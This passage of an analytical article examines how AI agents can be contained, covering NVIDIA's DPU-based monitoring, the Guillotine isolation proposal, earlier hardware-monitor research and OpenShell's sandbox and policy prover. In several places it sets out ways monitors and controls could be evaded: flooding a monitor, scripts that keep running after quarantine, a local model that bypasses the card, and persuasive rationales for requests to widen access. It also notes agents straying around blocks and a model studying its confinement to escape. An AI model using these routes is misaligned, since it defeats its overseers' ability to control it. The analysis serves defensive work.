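The decision can take much longer than this. Lockwood notes that Argus reports to an external security platform. If that platform has to trigger the response, the delay includes a trip across the network and perhaps a wait for a person. According to NVIDIA, as reported by Help Net Security, an integration by the software company ServiceNow can revoke an agent's access "within seconds". The table shows the most data that could leave in five milliseconds, three seconds, and the ten minutes an on-call engineer might take to respond.

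| Exposure time | At 1 gigabit a second | At 800 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 0.6 megabytes | 500 megabytes |
| 3 seconds | 375 megabytes | 300 gigabytes |
| 10 minutes | 75 gigabytes | 60 terabytes |

These are upper limits, and the real amounts would often be much smaller, because one agent seldom gets a whole link to itself and a new connection to a distant website starts slowly. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to get there and back, setting up an ordinary encrypted connection takes about 100 milliseconds before any of the file can leave. A monitor that recognized the forbidden address from the first packet could cut the connection in five milliseconds, well before that point. Once the connection is up, standard settings allow only about 14 kilobytes to go out before the sender must wait for a reply. The danger is greater when a fast connection is already open,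 for instance to a storage server in the same building.

Responding faster hardly helps protect small secrets. A 100-byte password takes about a billionth of a second to send on the fastest link, and it would fit in the first packet on any link. Only inline blocking could prevent the leak.

Five milliseconds is still short compared with one step of an agent's work, if going from prompt to reply to tool call takes five seconds. The quarantine would take effect long before the model could choose its next action, so it could end an attack that needs many decisions. It would do less against a script the agent had already written, because the script runs without waiting for the model. On a local network where a round trip takes a tenth of a millisecond, the script could complete about 50 requests in sequence before the quarantine took effect.

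All this assumes that one action is enough to reveal the problem. NVIDIA says that agents can work for hours on a task, and a gradual drift away from it may show only over many steps. Detection could then take minutes or hours, so saving a few milliseconds on enforcement would make no difference.

Inline blocking also delays every permitted request. An AI classifier that took 200 milliseconds would lengthen a five-second step by 4%, which most users would probably accept. The same delay on every storage request could make the server unusable. So it makes sense to check model calls and tool requests inline with a slow, careful method, and to leave bulk data to simple rules that the card's circuits can apply. Model replies often arrive a few words at a time, but the harness can't run a tool call until it has received the whole call. A proxy could therefore pass on most of the reply immediately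 and hold back only the end of the tool call until the check is done.

### What "shutdown" can mean

Stopping an agent could mean at least five things, and each leaves something running.

| Measure | What it stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing model calls | The agent's next decision | Commands already started, and scripts that need no model |
| Cutting the network | Traffic to and from the server | Programs on the host, including any that are damaging local files |
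| Killing the process | The agent's own program | Other programs it started, and copies on other servers |
| Revoking credentials | New access to accounts and services | Local programs, and some sessions that are already open |
| Cutting the power | Everything on that server | Copies elsewhere, and jobs on outside services |

Refusing model calls is the natural response for a card on the path to the model, and probably the least disruptive. It works only if the agent has no other model to call. A small open model stored on the host could answer the harness's calls without any message reaching the card, perhaps well enough to finish a simple job.

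A DPU can also cut the network, though on a GPU server the operator would have to cut the east-west links as well. Cutting the network can do damage, because programs that keep their files on network storage may stop halfway through writing them.

Killing a process is different because the host's operating system normally does it. WWT writes that when the DOCA software detects a threat, it can stop network activity and enforce rules on file requests. Neither action ends a process. The card could send a kill request to software on the host, but a compromised host might not carry it out. Even on an uncompromised host, the program may start again, because Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers, restarts a container by default when its program exits.

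Revoking credentials is the only measure that also works against copies of the agent on other machines. If a copy is running on a server with no DPU, cancelling its password or access key will still lock it out of the company's accounts. However, many services issue temporary passes, and some of these keep working until they expire.

Cutting the power stops the most at once, though like every other measure it can't recall a file the agent has already published. It also stops every other agent on the server and erases the memory investigators would want to examine, and the server may restart the agent when it comes back on. If the agent isn't causing serious damage on the host, it would often be better to cut the server's network connection and revoke the agent's credentials first, then inspect the memory, and then kill the process. A DPU suits that order because it has its own management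 connection and can keep watching after the server has lost its network.

### False alarms

The more drastic the response, the more harm a false alarm does. A rack running 11,000 agents, each taking one action every five seconds, would produce about 190 million actions a day. Suppose that one in ten million is harmful, or 19 a day, and that the monitor catches 99% of those and wrongly flags only one in a million harmless actions. It would then raise about 19 true alarms and 190 false ones a day, so only about 9% of its alarms would be right.

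These rates are invented, and a real system might do better or worse. But when harmful actions are very rare, even an accurate monitor will mostly flag harmless ones. In a rack of 11,000 agents, 190 false alarms are a nuisance if each one blocks a single request, but operators would soon turn off the automatic response if each one cut off a whole server.

Blocking a harmless request also carries risk. NVIDIA says that agents can stray from their tasks when an action is blocked, Help Net Security reports, so a false alarm could lead a well-behaved agent to look for a way around the block. Attackers could also trick an agent into doing something that looks suspicious so that the monitor shuts down a service the company needs.

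### Failing open and failing closed

A monitor can also fail because the proxy crashes, the classifier takes too long, or the card gets more traffic than it can read. A system that fails open then lets traffic through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks it. Failing closed is an established choice. *About reverse proxy deployment*, from the web security company Fastly, describes a firewall that sits in the path of incoming traffic and blocks all of it if the firewall's monitoring program is down.

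The effect of a failure in Sentry probably depends on which part fails. If the whole card failed, traffic through it would stop, because it is also the network card. If only the proxy crashed, the outcome would depend on whether the card's circuits were configured to forward traffic without it. The ConnectX-9 cards would presumably keep applying the last rules they had received. A classifier outside the traffic path fails open unless the designers add another safeguard, because requests proceed without waiting for its output.

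An agent could exploit either choice by flooding the monitor with harmless requests. If the system fails open, the agent could slip a forbidden request through while the monitor is overloaded, and if it fails closed, the flood would cause an outage. A company might reasonably fail closed for uploads to the outside world and fail open for reading internal documentation, where an outage would do more harm than a missed violation. Before buying, a customer would want to know which choice applies to each component and whether they can change it.

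### Guillotine, a more drastic design

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system that always fails closed. It is a research idea presented at a workshop, and it requires processors that nobody makes. Unlike Sentry, which is meant for a company's working agents, Guillotine is meant for a future model that might threaten humanity and study its own confinement to escape.

Guillotine would run the model and its monitor on separate processor cores with separate memory. The model's cores would have no direct connection to a network card, disk or GPU. To use one of these devices, the model would write a request into a shared area of memory, and a monitoring core would examine the request and carry it out if it was acceptable. This would close most of the gaps in a DPU's coverage, because the model could reach devices only through a monitoring core. The monitoring cores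 could also pause the model, change its memory and switch its cores off. NVIDIA doesn't describe Sentry as doing any of these things.

Such thorough checking would make a model more expensive to run. AI servers are fast partly because GPUs exchange data directly, and Guillotine would put a check between the model and every device, including GPUs. Mickens and colleagues accept the added cost and want regulators to require Guillotine for models that pose systemic risks. They also want mathematical proof that the monitoring software is correct. Such a proof is more realistic for Guillotine than for the Linux system on a BlueField card, because Guillotine's software would have much less to do.

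The proposal has six levels of isolation. At the first, the model works normally under the usual checks. "Probation" adds restrictions or logging. "Severed" cuts off all the model's inputs and outputs but leaves the power on so that investigators can examine its memory. "Offline" switches off all the cores and physically disconnects the cables in a way that operators can reverse. "Decapitation" damages the cables, which someone must replace before the model can run again. "Immolation" destroys the equipment, for example by fire or flooding.

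Seven administrators control the level. Any three can tighten the restrictions, but five must agree to relax them. The monitoring software can tighten the restrictions by itself but can never relax them. A model that had won over four administrators therefore could not free itself or stop the other three from shutting it down. The control console and the monitoring cores also exchange regular signals, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. This would protect against an attack that silences the monitor, but a faulty cable would also take the system offline.

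Guillotine relies on someone else to supply the detector for bad behaviour, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a "black box". With the same detector, its false alarms would be as common as Sentry's, and much more disruptive at the higher levels. The design also confines the model, but an agent's harness and tools may run on another company's servers. Taking the model offline would then only block calls from those servers to the model, and a script that the agent had already started there would keep running.

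## What experiments on separate-hardware monitors have found

Guillotine is only a design, but researchers have been testing simpler monitors on separate cards for more than twenty years. Most of these experiments tested whether monitors could detect rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder inside a computer's operating system. Separate hardware should help most in that situation, because the attacker already controls the host. The experiments give much less evidence about agents that misuse tools they have permission to use. They also used older hardware than BlueField-4, so they provide evidence about the ideas and components behind Sentry, but not about Sentry as a whole.

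### Copilot and the twelve rootkits

In *Copilot*, Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) put a small single-board computer on a card that plugs into a server. The card read the server's memory directly, as Argus does. It sent its reports over its own cable to an administrator's laptop, which could raise an alarm if the reports stopped.

Copilot looked for changes to the kernel (the core of the operating system) rather than for particular rootkits. It computed hashes of the kernel's code, any add-on modules, and the system call table, which lists the function the kernel runs for each type of request from a program, such as opening a file. It recorded these hashes while the researchers believed the server was clean, then recomputed them every 30 seconds. A different hash meant that the kernel had changed, and an administrator had to decide whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary update.

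The team installed 12 publicly known rootkits, and Copilot detected each one within 30 seconds. That is a good result, but from a small sample. Even if the 12 had been chosen at random from all rootkits, a monitor that misses 22% of rootkits would catch all 12 about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The sample was also not random, since most of the 12 altered the system call table, the only table of its type that Copilot checked. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that a clever rootkit could have used one of the others.

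More frequent checks slowed the server down. With 90 simulated clients loading pages from a web server, throughput fell as follows:

| Time between checks | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% |
| None (continuous checking) | 13.52% |

Petroni and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the card and the processor competing for memory. The figures also give a rough estimate of how long each check took. If a check slows the server by 13.52% while it runs, an average loss of 0.84% over 30 seconds implies a check of about 1.9 seconds (30 × 0.84 ÷ 13.52). The five-second row implies about 1.4 seconds. Copilot therefore could not have responded within milliseconds, however often it ran.

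Periodic checks also miss short-lived changes. If a change lasts *d* seconds and a brief check runs every *T* seconds, the chance of catching the change is about *d*/*T*, so Copilot would catch a one-second change about once in 30 attempts. Petroni and colleagues suggest making the intervals random. This would stop an attacker from reliably timing changes to fall between checks, but it wouldn't raise the average chance of detection.

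Another limit matters more for Argus. The kernel's list of running programs changes constantly, and a card can't stop the kernel from changing the list while the card reads it, so it may read an entry halfway through an update. Petroni and colleagues doubted that repeated readings would solve this, and Copilot monitored only parts of memory that rarely change. Argus does report on running programs, so NVIDIA must have found some way to deal with inconsistent readings. It would be useful for NVIDIA to publish the error rate.

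Copilot also couldn't pause the processor or read its internal registers, so it couldn't guarantee that forbidden code had not run. Its hashes would have stayed the same if a program had deleted a company's database through ordinary commands, because deleting a file doesn't alter the kernel's code.

### The semantic gap

Security rules usually concern files, programs and network connections, but a card reading memory gets only numbers. Researchers call this the semantic gap. *SoK*, a 2014 survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues, reviewed tools that try to bridge it. Most of these tools watch a virtual machine from outside, but a monitor on a card has the same problem.

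The survey cites a count of the data structures in one running Linux kernel, whose core alone contained 29,488 of them, of 231 types. To list the running programs, a monitor typically finds the start of the kernel's own list and reads it entry by entry. This misses any program that is running but isn't on the list. The monitor can instead search all of memory for anything that resembles an entry, but it may then read entries that the kernel is in the middle of changing and raise a false alarm.

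The layout of these structures also changes. In 2014 a new Linux kernel came out every two to three months, and any release could move the fields a monitor relied on. Jain and colleagues concluded that tools written by hand for particular versions could not keep up. Argus relies on a map for each kernel version, so its coverage depends on how quickly NVIDIA produces those maps. A customer who installs an urgent kernel update before its map is ready might lose some visibility until the map arrives.

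The survey's most important finding is that every solution it examined relied on the monitored operating system being trustworthy, although the usual reason for monitoring from outside is that it might not be. Jain and colleagues distinguish the engineering problem of interpreting a normal kernel's memory from the security problem of interpreting the memory of a kernel that an attacker has rearranged to mislead the monitor. The tools in the survey addressed only the engineering problem. An attacker with no access to the card could therefore still control what it reports by rearranging the memory it reads.

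One partial remedy is for the monitor to recognize a data structure by fields that an attacker can't alter without crashing the kernel. Some researchers found such fields by changing each field in turn on a clean system and noting which changes caused a crash. A monitor that relies on these fields is harder to deceive, but it can still mistake other data for the structure, so it misses fewer structures but raises more false alarms.

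Another remedy is to have the monitored software report on itself. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) modified code on a computer's main processor so that it sent descriptions of its behaviour to an isolated co-processor. This removes much of the guesswork from monitoring, but it requires modifying the software, which Copilot and Argus do not. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a harness that sends the card a record of every tool call. The card could interpret such a record easily, but a compromised host could send a false one, so the record would be most useful if the card compared it with the actual traffic.

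Jain and colleagues also found that the systems that prevented violations all intervened at the moment of the action, for example by making parts of memory read-only. Those that scanned memory while the monitored system ran detected rootkits only after infection. Argus also reads memory from outside, so it probably detects violations rather than preventing them.

The host may partly control what a card can read. Many servers have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that limits which parts of memory each device may access. Jain and colleagues list it as a limitation of monitors like Copilot. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), a deployment guide for BlueField-3, requires administrators to switch the IOMMU on. Argus can still work if the IOMMU's settings permit it. But the host's operating system normally controls those settings,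 so a customer should ask what Argus would report if a compromised host used them to restrict the card's access.

### Faster readers of memory

Network cards have improved a lot since Copilot. *Remote Direct Memory Introspection* (2023) combined network cards that can read a server's memory with programmable network devices that analyse it. The system detected rootkits at high frequency without using any of the server's processor time.

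*BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025) describes the published system most similar to Argus, built on a BlueField-2, an NVIDIA card two generations older than BlueField-4. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at NVIDIA, so it is not independent evidence, but it was peer-reviewed and appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium. In the laboratory, the system monitored tens of virtual machines at once, with delays measured in microseconds, and it both detected compromised machines and cut them off from the network.

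Orenbach and colleagues report that BlueGuard detected problems 4.3 times as fast as systems from earlier research. This figure is more informative than the "up to 1,000x" NVIDIA claims for DOCA, because NVIDIA doesn't name a baseline.

Like Argus, Copilot used none of the server's processor time, but it still reduced throughput by up to 13.52% because it competed for memory. This is a reason for some caution about the phrase "zero-overhead", which NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* uses to describe Argus's design. The loss is probably small now, because modern servers have far more memory bandwidth and Orenbach and colleagues say BlueGuard did not hinder the host. A customer whose application is limited by memory speed would still want to measure it.

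### How much of the traffic a BlueField-3 can examine

A card advertised at 400 gigabits a second can't run every type of check at that speed. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026) modelled the main parts of a BlueField-3 in *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* ("SmartNIC" is a common name for programmable network cards, including DPUs). The bandwidth column below shows how fast each part can move data to and from memory.

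| Part | What it can do | Memory bandwidth, gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded switch | Match packet headers, count packets, measure rates | 400 |
| Data-path accelerator | Run general programs on 256 slow threads | 200 if the working data fits in 1.5 megabytes, otherwise 8 |
| Arm cores | Run general programs on 16 faster cores | 610 |
| Host processor, for comparison | Run general programs | 1,560 |

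The embedded switch is the only part that easily handles every packet, but it can't read a message's contents. The Arm cores can run almost any check but are further from the traffic path.

Chang and colleagues worked through the example of a detector for denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood one target with traffic. The switch measures how much traffic each destination receives and passes only the suspicious packets to the accelerator, which counts how many different sources they came from. At full speed, with the smallest packets, the card receives 595 million packets a second. The accelerator has to read or write about 1,344 bits for each packet it examines, so examining every packet would require about 800 gigabits a second. It can handle 200 gigabits a second if its data fits in the 1.5-megabyte cache, which is enough to examine 25% of the traffic. If the data doesn't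 fit, it can handle 8 gigabits a second, which is enough to examine 1%.

The detector's data filled the cache exactly, so even a slightly larger table would cause that collapse. These results come from a simulator, and Chang and colleagues aim only for approximate accuracy. They also had to assume the speed of several internal links because no public benchmarks existed. But a twenty-five-fold drop would matter even if the exact numbers are off, and an attacker could push a monitor towards it by generating many different connections.

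The same method gives a rough limit for a proxy like Tower. A proxy reads each message and writes it out again, so it needs at least two bits of memory traffic for each bit of network traffic. At a network speed of 400 gigabits a second, it would need 800 gigabits a second of memory bandwidth, but the Arm cores have only 610. Memory alone would limit a proxy on a BlueField-3 to about 305 gigabits a second, unless much of the data stayed in the processor's caches, and decryption and analysis would reduce this further. By NVIDIA's figures, BlueField-4 would have about 2,440 gigabits a second of memory bandwidth and a proxy would need 1,600, so memory would no longer be the first obstacle. These limits matter for bulk data, since agents' conversations with their models need far less bandwidth.

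More bandwidth doesn't speed up every task. *Employ SmartNICs' Data Path Accelerators for Ordered Key-Value Stores* (2026) compared two BlueField-3 models, one with a single memory channel for its accelerator and one with two. With keys spread evenly over one of the data sets, both models looked up items at the same rate, because the accelerator spent most of its time waiting for each piece of data to arrive. A monitor that follows a kernel's list of programs from entry to entry has similar waits, so it may gain less from BlueField-4 than the headline figures suggest.

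The general-purpose cores have limited earlier BlueField cards. *XenoFlow* (2025) summarizes a comparison in which BlueField-2's Arm cores were slower than x86 servers with similar core counts and clock speeds, except at tasks for which the card had dedicated circuits. It also describes Laconic, a system that ran on a BlueField-2 and distributed web requests among servers. Laconic's speed was limited because it processed short connections entirely on the Arm cores. *TurboRetry* (2026) found that low delay and high throughput are also hard to achieve together on BlueField-3 when network functions are moved from the host to the card. BlueField-4's 64 newer cores should do much better, but the earlier results are a reason to ask for Tower's throughput with inspection switched on, as well as the card's 800-gigabit rating.

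### Programs that share a card

Sentry combines several programs on one card, and they can interfere with each other. As a small example, NVIDIA's 2026 guide describes installing Argus on the same BlueField-3 as a service that routes all of the server's traffic. If a burst of traffic kept the Arm cores busy, Argus might detect an intrusion later than it would on an idle card.

Research on other programmable cards shows that this problem is real and that designers can reduce it. In 2024 Khalilov, Chrapek and colleagues analysed existing cards that process packets on the path of the traffic, and found that the cards could not adequately guarantee each user a share of the processing power or of the input and output capacity. This is partly because nobody can predict how long a customer's program will take to handle a packet.

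Grant, Yelam and colleagues (2020), in *SmartNIC Performance Isolation with FairNIC*, had already shown how to divide a card more fairly. Their system kept one program from filling the processor's cache and shared out access to the dedicated circuits. They ran a virtual switch and a data store side by side on one card, and neither slowed the other. But they dealt only with performance and called for separate work on security, since a program that gets its fair share of processor time may still be able to read or alter another program's data.

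*SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC* (Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for a card whose hardware isolates each program from the others and from the data centre's operator. This is stricter than the separation NVIDIA emphasizes, which is between the card and the host. James Mickens co-wrote both this paper and the later Guillotine proposal.

The strength of isolation matters because Sentry's components face very different risks. Tower has to interpret messages written by an agent or by someone manipulating it, while Argus only reads memory and Flow's rules come from the operator. If a malicious message exploited a bug in Tower, strong isolation would confine the damage to Tower, and Flow could still block traffic to forbidden addresses. With weak isolation, the attacker might reach all the card's controls. The routing service in NVIDIA's guide runs in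 a container, which gives some protection, but containers on one card share a kernel.

There are simpler conflicts too. Chang and colleagues note that on BlueField-3, forwarding, access rules, the separation of customers and traffic measurement all use the same tables in the embedded switch, so one program that fills them affects the rest. They left competition between different customers' programs to future work.

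### The claim that attackers cannot tamper with the card

Whether NVIDIA's claim holds depends first on how the operator has set up the card. *SkimROOT* (2025), a project that filtered physics data on a BlueField-3, describes one mode in which all traffic to and from the host passes through the card's processing, and another in which the card acts as a separate server and traffic can reach the host without that processing. It also says that a BlueField-3 can accept remote logins from the host, but in the zero-trust mode that NVIDIA recommends for untrusted hosts, the host has no access to the card's management functions. The settings alone can therefore make a BlueField-3 fail two of Anderson's tests, that the mechanism is always invoked and that nobody can tamper with it.

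Software bugs are the other concern. Jain and colleagues compared Linux with Xen, a much smaller program that keeps virtual machines apart. Between 2006 and early 2014, researchers and vendors reported 903 vulnerabilities in Linux, which had about 12 million lines of code, and 24 in Xen, which had half a million. A BlueField-3 runs Linux, so the Linux figure is the relevant one. It somewhat overstates the danger, because many Linux bugs affect features that the card doesn't use and others require a login on the machine. Still, it makes the word "cannot" hard to accept for software this large.

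Checking the card's software at startup doesn't remove the risk. Chevalier and colleagues point out that a manufacturer's signature on firmware lets a computer refuse altered versions when it starts, but doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a bug in the genuine version while it runs. Attestation has the same limitation when it covers only what the card has loaded.

For someone relying on a DPU to contain an agent, the access an attack requires matters at least as much as its severity score. A moderate flaw that any program on the host could exploit would undermine the card's purpose, while a severe flaw that requires a login on the management network would be less urgent, as long as the agent can't get onto that network. A flaw in how Tower reads messages could be the worst, since an attacker might need only to get the agent to send or receive a certain text. The time it takes to install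 a fix also matters, and may be long if updating the card interrupts the server's network connection.

The cards' management system needs to be secured in any case. According to NVIDIA's 2026 guide, the management controllers on the cards come with a publicly documented default password, which administrators have to change at first login. On BlueField-3, the controller and the card's operating system also share one physical management connection.

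### What Cisco tested in Atlanta, and what it left pending

Tests of a complete installation are rarer than tests of components. In August, Cisco (2026), which sells networking and security equipment, published a case study of an AI system it built in an Atlanta laboratory. The system has ten servers and 16 NVIDIA GPUs, which run five models. Its BlueField-3 cards serve mainly as network connections, and the case study doesn't test Sentry. The main controls on what programs may do are Cilium, which enforces network rules, and Tetragon, which watches kernel activity and can block it. Both run on the hosts. A third product, Cisco AI Defense, checks the prompts and replies.

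The case study is useful because Cisco lists what it did not test alongside what it did.

| Area | Tested or working | Pending or not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Detection of malicious instructions in prompts and of malicious replies; single-message attack tests | Attacks that develop over several messages |
| Keeping data on the premises | The inspection software runs on Cisco's own servers | Independent capture of outgoing traffic to confirm that no prompts or replies leave |
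| Network rules between programs | Rules installed that block everything not expressly allowed | Attempts to break those rules or to move from one program to another |
| Outer firewall | Installed in the rack | Configuration |
| Monitoring | About 130,000 to 160,000 events a day recorded from one cluster | Export of the same records from the other cluster |
| Failures | | Deliberately breaking components to see what happens |

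Cisco had not yet run the tests that matter most for containment. It had installed the blocking rules but had not tried to send forbidden traffic, and confirming that permitted traffic arrives does not show whether the system blocks the rest. It also had not tested what happens when a component fails, which would have shown whether each control fails open or closed.

Cisco's design has five nested boundaries, and the case study says that a compromised program would have to cross all of them to send data to the internet. When it was published, only three were in place. The two outermost, including the outer firewall, were still planned. Cisco states this clearly and describes the system as validated in a laboratory, not as a fully hardened production system.

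A comparable report on Sentry would need to include attempts to send forbidden data by each route out of the server, with the card under heavy load and with individual components switched off. It would also need to count the legitimate actions the card blocked.

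## What has been tested in the open software layer: OpenShell

OpenShell, the part of NVIDIA's platform that runs on the host, is easier to judge than Sentry. Its source code is public, and NVIDIA has documented each setting and tested the software against hostile agents. It is also new. According to NVIDIA, it has a stable release schedule only from version 0.1 onward, and Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, ships OpenShell's sandboxing to customers as a "Developer Preview".

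### Sandbox, supervisor and gateway

Each agent runs in a sandbox. A separate program called the supervisor decides which of the agent's requests may leave the sandbox, and another program, the gateway, distributes policies to all the supervisors. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the sandbox software never makes policy decisions, because it runs on the same side of the boundary as the untrusted agent.

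Two Linux kernel features, Landlock and seccomp, confine the agent inside the sandbox. Landlock limits which files a program can open. Under the defaults in NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the agent can read system folders, can write to its working folder and a temporary one, and can't open anything else unless the policy lists it. Seccomp filters system calls, and OpenShell uses it to block calls that would help the agent attach a new disk, read another program's memory or load code into the kernel. Any program the agent starts inherits both limits, so the agent gains no extra access by writing a script.

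Network traffic can leave only through a channel to the supervisor. If the agent runs curl, a common program for making web requests, the sandbox identifies curl from the kernel's records, so the agent can't pass one program off as another. The sandbox then forwards the request to the supervisor, which checks the destination and the program against the policy before opening the real connection itself. OpenShell also stores a hash of each authorized program on first use and refuses later requests from that program if it has changed.

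The supervisor can read most of this traffic because OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and configures common programs there to trust it. A proxy on a DPU would need the same arrangement, but it is easier to set up in OpenShell, which prepares the environment in which the programs start. An operator can exempt a connection, for instance when the remote service requires the client's own certificate, and the supervisor then forwards the traffic without reading it.

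The agent never holds real passwords or access keys. It puts a placeholder in its requests where the key would go, and the supervisor swaps in the real key only if the request is going to a destination approved for that key. An agent that published its placeholder on a public website would give away nothing useful. It could still misuse the key through the supervisor, within the policy's limits, but that is less dangerous than a stolen key that somebody else could use for months.

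The gateway creates and deletes sandboxes, checks users' identities and supplies the supervisors with policies and credentials. Each supervisor gets a token that works for only one sandbox, so someone who stole it couldn't use it to manage other sandboxes. The gateway is a more valuable target, since anyone who took it over could presumably loosen the policy of every agent it manages.

OpenShell mostly fails closed. The agent can't start until the supervisor has confirmed the boundary, and if the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent and eventually shuts it down. By default, though, if OpenShell can't apply some of the operator's file rules, it may skip them and issue a high-severity warning. NVIDIA offers a stricter setting that prevents the agent from starting in that case.

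The separation between sandbox and supervisor is a recent improvement. NVIDIA's earlier documentation describes the supervisor as running inside every sandbox workload, where it launched the agent as a restricted child process. An agent that broke out of those restrictions would have been in the same workload as the program that checked its requests.

### A policy for reading without writing

Suppose a company wants its coding agent to read bug reports from an issue tracker but never to change them. In simplified form, the policy might be:

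```yaml
network_policies:
  issue_tracker:
    endpoints:
      - host: tracker.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

Every web request has a method, such as GET for fetching data or POST for submitting it. The "protocol" line makes the supervisor check the method and path of each request, and the "access" line limits the agent to read-only methods. The supervisor forwards the request if the agent uses curl to fetch a bug report, but if the agent uses curl to post a comment, the supervisor blocks the request and returns "403 Forbidden" with a description of the violation. A Python script couldn't fetch the report, because the policy lists only curl.

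Two of these lines are easy to leave out. Without the "protocol" line, the supervisor still checks the host, port and program, but lets the agent use any method. Without the "enforcement" line, OpenShell defaults to "audit", which logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to find out whether the rules would interrupt legitimate work, then switching to enforcement. That is sensible, but if the operator forgets to switch, the agent's forbidden comments will still be posted to the tracker.

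Even with every line in place, the method doesn't always show what a request does. In GraphQL, a query language that many services use, a request to read and a request to delete may differ only in the body, so OpenShell has a separate inspection mode for it. Reading can also leak data. An agent could put a stolen password in the address of a page it requests, which would send the password to the website. This matters mainly when someone outside the company owns the site. NVIDIA warns that every allowed endpoint is a possible route for stolen data.

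### What the policy prover proves

A real policy may have dozens of entries that can combine in ways their author didn't foresee. For example, one entry might give an agent read-only access to a repository's web interface, while another lets Git, the standard program for sharing code, connect to the repository. The agent could then change the repository through Git if the credential permits changes.

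The policy prover searches for such combinations. In March, a developer who goes by zredlined on GitHub proposed a first version in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)* (zredlined, 2026). This version was designed to check whether data could leave the sandbox and whether the agent could write when the policy intended read-only access. For the first question, it traced routes from files the agent could read to channels it could write to. For the second, it considered what the installed programs could do, what the credentials permitted and which protocols escaped inspection.

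The prover translates all this into logical constraints and passes them to Z3, a solver that looks for values that would make a formula true or shows that none exist. An action *a* can be described by its program, destination, method, path and credential. Let A(*a*) mean that the policy, credentials and programs together make the action possible, and let B(*a*) mean that the action lies within a boundary set by the operator. The solver then looks for an action that satisfies

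A(*a*) and not B(*a*).

Suppose the boundary allows only GET requests to a repository, and somebody adds a rule that allows PUT requests, which create or replace files, anywhere in the documentation folder. The solver can then return a specific forbidden action, such as a PUT request to one file in that folder. If the operator removes the rule, the solver finds no such action, which proves that everything the modelled policy permits is within the boundary. Ordinary testing can't prove this because there are too many possible paths to try. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) cites a precedent in cloud computing, earlier work at AWS on proving properties of access policies.

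The proof covers only what NVIDIA's *OpenShell* calls "modeled permissions". If the model describes a program as able to download files but the program can also upload them, the solver will miss the uploads. It will also miss any powers a credential has beyond those the model records. The proof also assumes that the supervisor enforces the policy correctly. If a bug made the supervisor misread a path, the agent could get past the supervisor even though the proof about the policy was sound.

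Some researchers are trying to verify the enforcement software as well. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, assume that the AI could take any action and require the software around it to enforce the boundary in every case. Their guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI behaves, but it too covers only the events they have modelled. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine with a machine-checked proof. The engine is also "stateful", so its decisions can depend on what the agent has done before. It could, for example, forbid uploads once an agent has read a confidential file, whereas the policy for the issue tracker evaluates each request separately.

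### Who chooses the boundary

An operator can't use the prover to decide what the boundary should be. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called NVIDIA's platform a step in the right direction but asked what a good policy would look like. In comments reported in ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026), he said that giving an agent the minimum access it needs is "tricky and non-trivial".

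When a company asks an agent to fix a bug, nobody knows in advance which documentation it will need to read or which software packages it will need to download, because finding that out is part of the job. A tight policy may stop the agent before it finishes, while a loose one gives it access the job doesn't need.

Justin Boitano, NVIDIA's vice president of enterprise AI, told reporters that developers can "formally verify an agent has enough authority to do its job and no more", according to ETV Bharat. This overstates what the prover does. It can show that a policy stays inside a boundary, but showing that the policy gives exactly enough authority for a job would require a formal description of the job, which an instruction like "Fix this bug" doesn't provide.

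A better reply to Fernandes is that the operator doesn't have to get the policy right at the start, because the agent can begin with very little access and ask for more. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how an agent can propose a narrow change after OpenShell refuses a request. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal, and an approved rule takes effect while the agent keeps running. One example proposal would allow PUT requests to a single documentation folder in one repository. Deciding whether to grant this permission is much easier than predicting every permission the agent will need.

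NVIDIA advises developers to approve a proposal only when the structured rule matches the access they intend to grant. This is good advice because each proposal comes with a rationale, which a misbehaving agent could presumably make persuasive.

Review takes time, though. If each of the 11,000 agents on a rack made one proposal a day and each review took a minute, reviewing them all would take about 23 people eight hours a day. Some reviewers would probably start approving proposals without reading them. In its March launch post, NVIDIA compared running an agent that needs constant approvals to babysitting.

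OpenShell can therefore automate some approvals. As of May, according to zredlined (2026), the gateway runs the prover on the policy change and approves the proposal in about a second if the prover finds no new risk. Otherwise the proposal waits for a reviewer, with the prover's findings attached. NVIDIA says these findings include reaching a new host with credentials, using a new HTTP method and reaching cloud metadata addresses, from which a rented machine can often obtain credentials.

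The prover checks only for new risks, so it won't flag a weakness that was in the policy from the beginning. NVIDIA's examples of new risks don't include reaching a new host without credentials, although an agent needs no credentials to send a stolen file to a stranger's website. The examples may be incomplete, but anyone worried about leaks should find out whether proposals for this kind of access are approved automatically. Approved rules last until the operator destroys the sandbox, so an agent that runs for weeks could accumulate far more access than any one task requires.

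IronCurtain, an open-source project by the security engineer Niels Provos, is meant to make policies easier to write. The user writes principles in plain English, and a language model turns them into rules for each tool, according to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026). Other steps generate test cases and check that the rules match the original intent. Provos calls it an early research effort. It could help people who know what they want to forbid but can't express it in a policy language. It would help less with the problem Fernandes raised, because an operator who doesn't know what access an agent will need can't describe it in English either.

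### The experiment with 416 decisions

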